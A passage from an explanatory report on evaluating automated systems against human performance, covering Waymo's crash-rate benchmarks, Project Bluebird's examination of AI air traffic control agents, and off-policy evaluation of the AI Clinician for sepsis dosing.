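The human benchmark varies widely by location. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark but would be only 66% below Phoenix's. Using a national average for both cities would make Waymo look worse in San Francisco and better in Phoenix.

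Crash risk also varies within a city, so Waymo reweights the human rate by neighbourhood. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive equally in both, so their average is 4. If a robotaxi fleet drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the right benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. The method can't adjust for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates tend to be higher late at night, so the benchmark would be too low for a fleet that does a lot of night driving.

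The comparison must also define "crash" the same way for Waymo and for human drivers. Waymo has to report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. In 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Police records mostly include only crashes with more serious damage. Because raw counts would therefore compare crashes of different severity, the better studies count only those that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

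Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data would not count such a vehicle either. The comparison would therefore omit a Waymo that stopped suddenly and made two other cars collide.

A less obvious error is to compare Waymo's rate, which counts its vehicles in crashes per mile driven, with a human rate that counts crashes. Police records for the United States in 2022 show about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or about 1.8 vehicles per crash. The national human rate is therefore 3.3 per million miles when it counts vehicles, but 1.9 when it counts crashes. Dividing Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes by 1.8 would lower the estimated reduction in those crashes from 82% to about 68%.

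### Crashes that nobody reports

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Its adjusted human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which implies a recorded rate of about 2.56. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed share of unreported crashes, holding Waymo's own rate at 0.67.

| Share of human injury crashes unreported | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
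|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 74% |
| 10% | 2.85 | 76% |
| 32% (the published figure) | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

Correcting for under-reporting raises the human crash rate about 47% above the rate in police records, which adds about 8 percentage points to Waymo's estimated reduction. Waymo keeps its advantage under any reasonable value for the correction. But the interval of 79% to 85% accounts only for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes, and the uncertainty about under-reporting is at least as large. Waymo acknowledges that the share of crashes that go unreported may differ from city to city.

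The correction for unreported crashes matters far more for crashes that only damage property. Waymo's website gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and about 70% in another, which would multiply the recorded human rate by 2.5 or 3.3, respectively. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, which probably biases the comparison slightly against Waymo.

Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, because they have no occupants who could be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the automated vehicle. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

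Having no driver means one fewer person can be injured, which is a real benefit but not evidence of driving skill. Waymo responds that its airbags inflate whether or not anybody is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good response for the two larger counts in the first table, but a weaker one for serious injuries, because that count includes only three crashes.

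Scanlon and colleagues (2024) turned many of these lessons into the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist of good practice for comparing automated and human crash rates. Waymo says the checklist is on its way to becoming an international standard. It recommends aligning the two sets of data as closely as possible and using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. In one of its examples, a system that goes 1 million miles between crashes, against a benchmark of 750,000, has 25% fewer crashes, while a system that goes 500,000 miles, against a benchmark of 250,000, has 50% fewer. Both systems exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, so a reader comparing miles per crash might think them equally good.

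Scanlon also co-wrote the 56.7-million-mile study, so the checklist is not an independent test of Waymo's work. But it requires researchers to disclose their choices, so a critic can change one and see how it affects the result.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are the outcome that most people care about, and the one for which there is least evidence. Suppose that fatal crashes occur at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per mile and independently of one another. The number of them then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that a crash-free record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which so lucky a record would have only a 5% chance:

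$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 million miles without a fatal crash, the true rate could still be as high as one per 10 million miles, according to what statisticians call the rule of three.

In 2016 the American research organisation RAND used this reasoning to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. It took the human death rate as 1.09 per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate is roughly 275 million miles. Even a fleet whose true death rate was 80% below the human rate would fail this test about 45% of the time, because it would average 0.6 deaths over that distance.

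Test fleets can't practically drive this far before launch. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to shorten road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it. They also point out that the calculation assumes a constant rate of events, which is hard to justify when developers keep changing the system.

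Waymo's 271.3 million miles, though close to RAND's figure, don't settle the question, because that figure applies only if nobody has died and Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately. Each of its three crashes in the worst category involved a serious injury or a death, so up to three could have been fatal. The count of three may rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. The table extends the calculation to records that include fatal crashes.

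| Fatal crashes so far | Upper bound per 100 million miles, after 271.3 million | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Waymo's record therefore appears to rule out a death rate three times the national human rate, but does not yet show that its rate is lower than the human rate. The comparison is approximate because the national figure counts deaths, while Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes. The national figure also includes rural roads and freeways, which Waymo's figures leave out. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths.

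Indirect evidence suggests that Waymo's cars would also kill fewer people than human drivers do. Their rate of serious-injury crashes is about 95% lower, and it would be surprising if their rate of fatal crashes were not lower at all. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its system in place of the human drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, since a sober person keeping to the speed limit would presumably have avoided many of those crashes too. This evidence does not rule out a rare software fault that seldom causes minor crashes but occasionally kills someone.

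### The sober, attentive driver

The comparisons so far measure Waymo against the average for all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, because those people are on the road, and Waymo defends its choice on this ground. But British law and the new UN rules set the standard at a careful and competent driver, and doing better than the average does not automatically show that Waymo meets it.

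If impaired or distracted people drove 10% of all miles and crashed six times as often per mile as everyone else, the average crash rate would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 times the rate of sober, attentive drivers. Compared with those drivers alone, the benchmark for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.5 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 73%. The 10% and the sixfold crash rate are invented, because nobody has good figures for the real ones. Police can record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but no agency counts the miles that drunk people drive without crashing. For the same reason, Waymo has no real-world crash rate for the always-attentive model driver in its simulations.

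Waymo would be no better than attentive drivers only if their rate of injury crashes were no more than about 18% of the average. In Los Angeles, where Waymo's reduction is 65%, the figure is about 35%. Both figures seem too low to be likely. A careful driver can avoid drinking and using a phone but can't stop other people from driving into the car, which is how many crashes happen. Waymo's lead also doesn't depend on single-vehicle crashes, the kind associated with drunk drivers. Leaving them out of both totals still gives a reduction of 81%. The evidence therefore favours Waymo even over a good driver, though by an unknown amount, and this conclusion rests on an argument about attentive drivers, whose crash rate nobody has measured.

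Professional drivers would be a more natural comparison for a taxi, but Waymo says there are no public data on their crashes and mileage across the range of outcomes it reports. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) made an early attempt at this comparison, using human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Its rates for the various human and automated groups run from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, several times Waymo's injury benchmark, and its sources differ in what they count as a crash. The data included only about a million driverless miles from Waymo, so the study is more useful for showing that crash definitions matter than for judging professional drivers.

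RoSPA's objection that an overall figure hides differences between drivers and conditions applies here too. A fleet could beat the average while doing worse than experienced drivers in rain, or while becoming more dangerous to cyclists. Breaking the figures down is the best way to answer this objection. Waymo has 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so none of these groups appears to be at greater risk. Injury crashes are also down in every city with enough miles for a comparison.

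This addresses the objection as it applies to the machine but not to people, because no public data divide human miles by the driver's experience or sobriety. Dividing the data also leaves fewer crashes to analyse in each group. For example, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, while human drivers would have had 13, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

### New software and new cities

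Waymo's main results pool every version of its software since driverless service began. This gives a larger sample, but much of the record may come from software that is no longer on the road. Human drivers as a group change slowly. Jang points out in a paper on insurance that a new release can change a robotaxi fleet's risk overnight, and treats the cars of mid-2023 and mid-2024 as different risks.

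Waymo's airbag figures suggest how large such changes may be. An example on its website uses 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. If that count is comparable with the current total of 80, there were 46 more over the next 200.2 million miles, or 0.23 per million, about half the earlier rate. Better software may explain the drop, though new routes or revised crash counts may account for part of it. If the cars did become safer, the pooled figure understates how safe the recent ones are. Pooling would also hide, for months, any rise in crashes caused by a bad software release.

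By the rule of three, a new software release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers, whose rate is 0.21 per million miles. The whole fleet would cover that distance in three and a half weeks, assuming it drives 4 million miles a week. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles without one, or well over a year, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software by then.

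A new city raises a similar problem. More than 90% of the miles in Jang's data came from just three metropolitan areas, and a system that learned mostly on Phoenix's streets may do less well on San Francisco's denser grid. Insurers have long had a method for places with little history, called credibility weighting. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{estimated rate} = Z \times \text{local rate} + (1 - Z) \times \text{rate across all cities}$$

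where $Z$ runs from 0, for a place with no record, towards 1 as evidence accumulates. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, Jang obtained weights of 0.12 to 0.46. Even in the cities where Waymo already operates, then, more than half of the estimate came from elsewhere. For a city that it has yet to enter, all of it does.

Jang proposes giving more weight to cities with similar streets and traffic, but calculates that the advantage would become detectable only with about twelve cities. Until then, a regulator in Boston or Denver has to rely mainly on Waymo's own pre-release assessment. Waymo agrees that its crash record can check that assessment after deployment but not replace it. The record also reflects the work of the remote staff who advise the cars in confusing situations, so a city where the cars needed help more often would also be a test of those staff.

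## Air traffic control: AI agents sit the trainee controllers' examination

Waymo's crash rates come from cars that already carry passengers. Air traffic control has no comparable record of AI, because human controllers still decide how to keep aircraft apart. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) says that no system in operation automates those decisions. Existing tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, but don't suggest what to do. In September 2026, the American aviation regulator unveiled an $875 million AI tool. According to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), it will advise traffic managers on routes and schedules, while human controllers keep the planes separated.

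Carvell and colleagues at Project Bluebird, a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, the company that controls most of Britain's airspace, therefore rely on examiners. Their Machine Basic Training puts AI agents through an adapted version of the course that NATS gives its trainees. Instructors from the controllers' own college mark the agents' work, which makes this an unusually literal practitioner benchmark.

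### The course and its machine version

The human course lasts five months. Trainees study subjects such as law, weather and aircraft performance in the classroom, and practise directing simulated traffic through Medway, a fictional block of airspace, while someone playing the pilots answers them over a simulated radio. British regulations set out what the course must teach, and NATS keeps an internal index that links its training objectives to those requirements. Carvell and colleagues started from the 39 objectives, such as identifying separation problems, that NATS assesses in practical exercises, and left out the knowledge that NATS tests in written and oral examinations.

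The course grades trainees on six competencies, and the machine version keeps four of them.

| Competency | What a trainee must do | Machine version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, by a method that doesn't depend on further instructions | Included |
| Controlling | Give headings, climbs and descents that get each aircraft where it needs to go | Included |
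| Planning | Anticipate traffic and prepare for it | Included |
| Coordination | Make and keep agreements with neighbouring sectors about where and at what height aircraft cross over | Partly included, with the agreements fixed in advance |
| Communication | Use correct radio phrases and manage the frequency | Left out |
| Human factors | Recover from mistakes and respond well to training | Left out |

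In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers turned the objectives into 64 finer criteria. They put 39 of these in scope (a different list from the original 39), 3 partly in scope and 22 out of scope. They wanted to exclude anything that complicated the engineering but wasn't part of the core task of keeping aircraft apart. An agent sends its instructions as text, so it doesn't have to check that a pilot has repeated them correctly. It can also send several at once, whereas a human controller must speak them one at a time. These omissions make the agent's task easier in ways that matter for safety, because a pilot who mishears an instruction may climb into another aircraft's path.

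Agents can practise without limit on about 30 exercises of increasing difficulty. The examination consists of three other half-hour exercises, which the researchers hold back. An instructor watches each run, writes a report and gives every competency one of four grades: fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then uses all the reports to judge each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no numerical pass mark, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. Small, isolated errors rarely fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors or poor technique may.

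### How well the instructors agree

An examination that depends on judgement is useful only if different examiners reach similar judgements. To test whether they do, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each run independently. The researchers report a mean Spearman's rho of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64.

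Spearman's rho compares how two instructors rank the same runs. It is 1 if they put the runs in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. The reported figure is the average over pairs of instructors. Kendall's W compares all the instructors at once by adding up the ranks each run received and measuring how widely the totals spread. W is 1 when all the instructors agree, because the totals then spread as far as they can, and it is lower when they rank at random, because the totals bunch together.

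The two statistics are almost the same evidence expressed twice. With $m$ instructors and no tied ranks,

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

so a W of 0.64 among seven instructors implies a mean rho of (7 × 0.64 − 1) / 6 = 0.58. The formula also shows that seven instructors who ranked at random would still have a W of about 0.14.

The researchers shuffled the grades many times, and the real figures were far outside the range that chance produced, so the instructors are clearly responding to something in the runs. But two examiners whose marks correlate at 0.59 can still easily disagree about a borderline candidate. By the standard formula for pooled marks, the average of seven instructors' marks would have a reliability of about 0.91, though the examination doesn't pool marks this way. An instructor watches each run, and an assessor works from the written reports and can't easily correct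 for something the instructor missed.

Rank correlations also don't capture differences in how strictly instructors grade. If one instructor grades three runs as fully, mostly and partly achieved, and a stricter colleague grades the same three runs as mostly, partly and not achieved, their rho is 1, although they might disagree about who should pass. Carvell and colleagues partly address this problem by reporting that a measure sensitive to such differences gave similar results.

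They also found that instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees. This is reassuring, because instructors might have found a machine's style of control hard to judge. But they could still all share a bias, and agreement between them can't show that good grades predict safe control.

### Checking the simulator

Trainees take the examination on the college's simulator, but the agents took it in BluebirdDT, the project's "digital twin". A digital twin is a simulation that draws on data from the system it represents. The difference could matter because training specialists designed each exercise around particular conflicts between aircraft. If an aircraft climbed slightly faster in the twin than in the college's simulator, an intended conflict might disappear.

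To check for this, the researchers took instructions that trainees had given at the college between November 2024 and June 2025, issued them again in the twin and compared the resulting flight paths. Instructors suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change the conflicts. The average errors in the three examination exercises were much smaller, at 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles and 10 to 37 feet. In the exercise with the worst match, 92.1% of aircraft stayed within the limits, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports the same comparison for 31 practice exercises, all with average errors within the limits.

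The limits are generous. Each is half the minimum separation, so if two aircraft were each off by 2.5 miles in opposite directions, the errors could add up to the full 5 miles. The average errors are small enough that this matters only for a few outliers. A greater limitation is that the instructions came from trainees, so the comparison didn't test the twin with an agent that steers aircraft in ways no trainee would.

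The check also compares one simulator with another, so it supports the claim that agents and trainees face the same examination but doesn't show that real aircraft behave as they do in the simulators. The twin has a separate, probabilistic model for real traffic. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence needed to assure the twin for its intended use in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, and state that they do not yet claim to have done so.

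### Two agents and their grades

The first two candidates were called Hawk and Falcon. Hawk is a decision tree, a branching set of rules that its developers wrote after talking to controllers and instructors and studying the training materials. One set of rules is for safety and conflicts, and another is for shortening routes and getting aircraft up to their cruising heights. Falcon is an optimiser. It represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and heights, generates many variations, keeps the better ones and repeats this until a plan meets the safety constraints and gets the aircraft out of the sector efficiently.

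Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a learned policy. People wrote Hawk's rules, and Falcon searches for a new plan in each situation instead of applying a rule learned from data or earlier practice. There are therefore no published examination results for learned policies, which most need testing, though the method would apply to them.

Both agents took the examination in January 2025, and a revised Hawk took it again in August. The table gives the assessor's final judgements, with "pass" for satisfactory and "fail" for unsatisfactory.

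| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In January, Hawk failed coordination because three aircraft left the sector at the wrong height, one by a wide margin. Falcon passed because its developers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. By August, Hawk's developers had changed its rules to give priority to exit heights, spot conflicts sooner and position aircraft early. All the aircraft then left at the agreed height, and the assessor noted that Hawk was planning ahead.

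In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for the air navigation industry's trade body, CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS gives a further reason for one of the January failures. The team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the examination in real time. He doesn't name the agent, and he attributes the problem to processing power rather than the method. That distinction is useful to a developer, but it doesn't make the grade unfair, because a human controller who produced excellent plans too late would also fail.

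Hawk failed safety, the most important of the four competencies, both times. Pepper and colleagues describe the revised Hawk as close to a passing grade, which is true by the number of competencies passed.

### Why keeping aircraft apart wasn't enough

The assessor recorded no loss of separation in any of Falcon's exercises and wrote that Hawk's separation was "maintained throughout", meaning that every pair of aircraft stayed at least 5 miles or 1,000 feet apart. Safety was still unsatisfactory for both agents because, according to the assessor, Falcon had not "ensured" safety in multiple scenarios, and Hawk had given one unsafe clearance (an instruction permitting an aircraft to do something) and failed to ensure separation six times.

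The course teaches controllers to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no others. Predicting that the aircraft will miss one another is not enough.

Suppose one airliner is cruising at 30,000 feet. A second, at 26,000 feet, needs to climb to 34,000 feet, and the two routes cross. In three and a half minutes, the aircraft will be less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. An agent predicts that the second aircraft will climb at 2,000 feet per minute, which would put it at 33,000 feet by then, and clears it to climb to 34,000 feet. If the prediction is right, they cross with at least 3,000 feet between them vertically.

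A more careful controller clears the second aircraft only to 29,000 feet and lets it climb further once the routes have crossed. The table shows how high the climbing aircraft is when the two come within 5 miles of each other.

| What the climbing aircraft does | Cleared to 34,000 feet | Cleared to 29,000 feet first |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs at 2,000 feet per minute, as predicted | 33,000 feet (separated) | 29,000 feet (separated) |
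| Climbs at only 1,200 feet per minute | 30,200 feet (separation lost) | 29,000 feet (separated) |
| Starts its climb a minute and a half late | 30,000 feet (separation lost) | 29,000 feet (separated) |

Both clearances have the same outcome in the first row, so a tester who counts losses of separation would score them equally. The other rows show why an instructor would score them differently. The first clearance works only if the aircraft climbs at an average of at least about 1,430 feet per minute, which is 570 below the prediction. Errors of that size are common. When Pepper and colleagues predicted the descent rates of real Boeing 737-800s, their model was wrong by 566 feet per minute on average, which was 44% better than the industry's usual model, though descents are harder to predict than climbs. A controller who notices the slow climb can still intervene, but only if the radio is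 free and the pilot responds quickly.

The careful clearance requires the second aircraft to level off for a few minutes, which burns more fuel. An optimiser that seeks efficient paths will tend to avoid such a clearance unless someone specifies how much uncertainty to allow for. This may be part of why Falcon had trouble, though the assessor faulted Hawk for the same thing.

A clearance that remains safe without further instructions protects against the controller's failure, whether the controller is a person or a program. Software can stop or fall behind, as Cannon's account of the January trial shows. A program may not need such wide margins for slow climbs, because it doesn't get distracted as people do and can check every pair of aircraft every few seconds, correcting a slow climb as soon as it appears. But constant checking doesn't help when the radio is blocked or a pilot doesn't answer.

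The amount of evidence also favours the instructors. Three half-hour runs give only an hour and a half of control, and by the rule of three, no losses of separation in that time is compatible with a rate as high as two an hour. The six failures to ensure separation are much more informative than the absence of a loss. Here the process measure detected a danger that the outcome measure was far too coarse to show.

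### Expert rules and the retest

A drawback of marking technique is that examiners may reward agents for resembling them. Hawk's rules came from controllers, instructors and the college's materials, and the instructors then graded it on the technique the college teaches. The lowest grade covers "a lack of technique" as well as major errors. Carvell and colleagues acknowledge that Hawk scored higher than Falcon on controlling in January partly because instructors could recognise what Hawk was doing. Falcon's solutions departed further from the taught methods because it chose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones.

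Examiners may be right to prefer familiar technique, because orderly control is easier for pilots and neighbouring controllers to predict and for supervisors to check. But an unfamiliar method could be just as safe and still get a poor grade, and familiar-looking control could hide a fault that examiners don't think to look for because human trainees never have it. Hawk failed on safety despite its expert rules, which is some evidence that the grades don't depend only on resemblance to human technique.

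A better way to separate technique from safety would be to run both agents through thousands of simulated hours, with realistic variation in climb rates and pilots' delays, and count the losses of separation. The twin can already vary aircraft performance, and it runs simple scenarios up to 200 times faster than real time. If agents with good grades lost separation less often, that would support the grades with evidence other than the examiners' opinion. This evidence would still depend on the simulator, and it would be weaker if the simulator were built on the same expert knowledge as the agent. Insulin dosing shows this problem more clearly.

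Another weakness of the August retest is that it probably reused the January exercises. Hawk's developers had read the assessor's comments from January and changed the rules that produced the faults. Trainees also improve this way, but a fair retest then needs new exercises. Carvell and colleagues refer to "the 3 summative exercises used to assess the agents", and the assessor's comments from August mention "all 3 summative exercises", which suggests that Hawk faced the same three both times. If so, the exercises were no longer a hidden test in August, even if the developers never opened the files, because they had learned some of the content from the comments.

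Some of the changes, such as looking for conflicts earlier, should help in any traffic. Others may have helped mainly in these three exercises. Differences between instructors can't explain the measured improvement in exit heights, but assessments of planning and controlling depend more on opinion. Testing the old and new versions of Hawk on the same unseen exercises, with the same instructors, would show how much of the improvement carries over to new exercises.

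### Learned agents and live traffic

Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents in Project Bluebird, including some that use reinforcement learning, but report examination trials only for Hawk and Falcon. The published tasks for learned agents are much simpler than the examination. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial sector with two aircraft in the steering scenarios and one in the climbing and descending scenarios.

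Some work outside the project is simpler still. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to guide a single aircraft around a circular no-fly zone on a flat grid. At each step it could turn 5 degrees left or right, or carry straight on. The agent avoided the zone in the example they present, but there was no second aircraft, so it had no separation to maintain or ensure. Carvell and colleagues blame simplifications like these for the slow progress of automation over half a century, and see the trainee course as a compromise between such exercises and the full job.

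Project Bluebird has released its simulator as open-source software, and its *bluebird-gymnasium* provides training environments with five sectors. Medway isn't among them, because NATS treats its training exercises as proprietary. Independent researchers can therefore train agents in the same kind of simulator, but can't repeat the examination that Hawk failed. Carvell and colleagues plan to publish an equivalent set of exercises, and would need to keep some back for testing.

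The next step towards real traffic is a shadow-mode trial, which Karp and Iannotta describe in *Aerospace America* as planned for 2026. An agent would receive live flight data but send instructions only to simulated aircraft inside the twin. Researchers would compare its performance with that of the human controllers handling the same traffic, and a one-way data link would stop the agent's decisions from reaching the operations room. In an earlier trial with historical traffic, an agent handled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers directed the layer above and then commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising". NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) reports two awards for the project but no results from a live trial.

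Shadow mode would replace hand-made exercises with real traffic, including the bad weather and awkward timing that controllers face. But the comparison would still depend on simulation. Once the agent turns an aircraft that the human controller leaves alone, the simulated aircraft and the real one follow different paths, and everything that happens to the simulated one afterwards depends on the digital twin. Controllers in neighbouring sectors also respond to the real traffic, so the trial can't show how they would have responded to the agent's decisions.

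### What a pass would show

Researchers have tested language models on the American medical licensing and bar examinations because these standards already exist and the public broadly trusts them. British officials are likewise adapting driving-test competencies for self-driving vehicles. As with driving tests, though, good marks are weaker evidence of a machine's later behaviour than of a person's. A confused trainee will probably ask for help, but Hawk could meet every criterion in scope and still have no rule for an aircraft whose radio has failed.

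For people, a pass also means less than the word "licensed" suggests. Pepper and colleagues describe these as trainees' first simulator examinations, and passing them lets a trainee start more advanced training. Carvell and colleagues call the course an early stage of training. Trainees do not get sole charge of real aircraft after five months, so an AI agent that passed would have matched a trainee who is not yet allowed to do the job.

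If a learned agent passed on exercises it had never seen, that would show it can apply the basic technique to a modest amount of traffic in a fictional sector, without radio work. This would be a good reason to try it on harder exercises and then in shadow mode. If it fails on safety, there is good reason not to go further yet. Human trainees later direct real aircraft beside a qualified controller who can take over at any moment. A learned agent would need an equivalent stage, and its supervisor would have to recognise its mistakes in time. That could be harder with an agent like Falcon, whose plans don't resemble anything the supervisor was taught.

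## Sepsis: estimating from hospital records whether a policy beats clinicians

Project Bluebird could examine its agents in a simulator because aircraft follow fairly predictable paths. The course of sepsis is less predictable, so researchers use hospital records, which contain many dosing decisions and show which patients survived. Since 2018, several groups have used such records to claim that a learned policy would treat patients better than clinicians do. To make that claim, they have to estimate what would have happened to patients under doses that most of them never received.

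### The AI Clinician

The best-known claim comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). The researchers believed that clinicians' use of fluids and vasopressors was suboptimal and probably harmed some patients, so they trained the AI Clinician to find better doses. Its data came from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, which later tested the system's advice on doctors, reports a training set of 17,083 patients. The AI Clinician divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states, and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

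Each treatment gets a return between −100 and +100, depending on how likely patients are to be alive after 90 days. Komorowski and colleagues first calculated the average return of the doses that clinicians had chosen. They then used policy iteration, which starts with a policy, works out the value of every state under it, switches each state to the dose with the highest value, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

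Komorowski and colleagues reported that the resulting policy's value was on average "reliably higher" than that of human clinicians. They also reported that mortality in a separate group of patients was lowest where the clinicians' doses matched the AI Clinician's.

Jeter and colleagues challenged the AI Clinician in February 2019 in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* They complained that medical AI researchers were making large promises with relatively little oversight. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They gave further details and pointed out that their work had to bridge two very different fields, intensive care and machine learning.

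Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the AI Clinician, make the more general criticism. They trained their own policy in much the same way, on 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, so their results are about the method and don't directly test the AI Clinician.

Gottesman and colleagues give good reason to disregard the finding about matching doses. They found that choosing doses at random also looks good on this check, as does never giving any drug. For vasopressors, the graphs for the learned, random and no-treatment policies were indistinguishable. The claim about value takes longer to assess because it depends on how researchers estimate the value of a policy that nobody has used.

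### Reweighting patients' histories

The usual method is importance sampling, which also corrected the crash rates from deliberately dangerous simulated traffic. Suppose that in some state, clinicians give a high dose to 20% of patients and a low dose to the rest, while a learned policy would always give the high dose. Of 1,000 recorded patients, 200 got the high dose, and 170 of those survived. Each of the 200 gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so that together they represent all 1,000, and the other 800 get a weight of zero. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the policy's estimated value is 5 × (170 × 100 − 30 × 100) / 1,000 = 70, which corresponds to 85% of patients surviving.

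A stay in intensive care involves many such decisions. The probability of a whole history $H$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$P_{\pi}(H) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy chooses dose $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the other terms describe how the patient arrives and how the patient's body responds. Let $\pi_e$ be the new policy and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy, meaning what the clinicians did. The value of the new policy is its average reward over all possible histories, and multiplying and dividing by $P_{\pi_b}(H)$ turns this into an average over histories that the clinicians produced:

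$$V^{\pi_e} = \sum_H P_{\pi_e}(H)\,R(H) = \sum_H P_{\pi_b}(H)\,\frac{P_{\pi_e}(H)}{P_{\pi_b}(H)}\,R(H)$$

The body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it, so all the terms about the patient cancel in the fraction. What remains is the weight of a history, and the estimate is the weighted average of the recorded rewards:

$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V}^{\pi_e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n$$

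This estimate does not require a model of how sepsis responds to drugs, and with enough patients it is correct on average if two conditions hold. First, clinicians must sometimes have given each dose that the new policy recommends, because otherwise there are no cases to reweight. Second, the recorded state must include everything that affected both the choice of dose and the outcome.

### How quickly the usable records run out

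If a policy recommends exactly one dose in each state, the numerator is 1 when the clinicians gave that dose and 0 when they didn't. A patient whose clinicians gave a different dose at even one step therefore gets a weight of zero.

The average stay in Gottesman's data is 13 four-hour steps. If clinicians choose the recommended dose 70% of the time at each step, independently of their earlier choices, they follow the policy for the whole stay in $0.7^{13}$, or 0.97%, of patients. The table applies this percentage to the 3,855 patients on whom Gottesman tested the policy, as if each had stayed for 13 steps.

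| Agreement at each step | Histories that match throughout | Patients out of 3,855 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | 0 or 1 |
| 70% | 0.97% | 37 |
| 80% | 5.5% | 212 |
| 90% | 25% | 980 |
| 95% | 51% | 1,979 |

At 70% agreement, each of the 37 patients has a weight of about 103. The weight also depends on how accurately the researchers estimate this agreement rate. If they estimated that clinicians chose the recommended dose 75% of the time instead of 70%, the weight would fall to about 42.

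Weights usually vary a lot between patients, which makes the problem worse. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would provide as much information, and a common formula for it is

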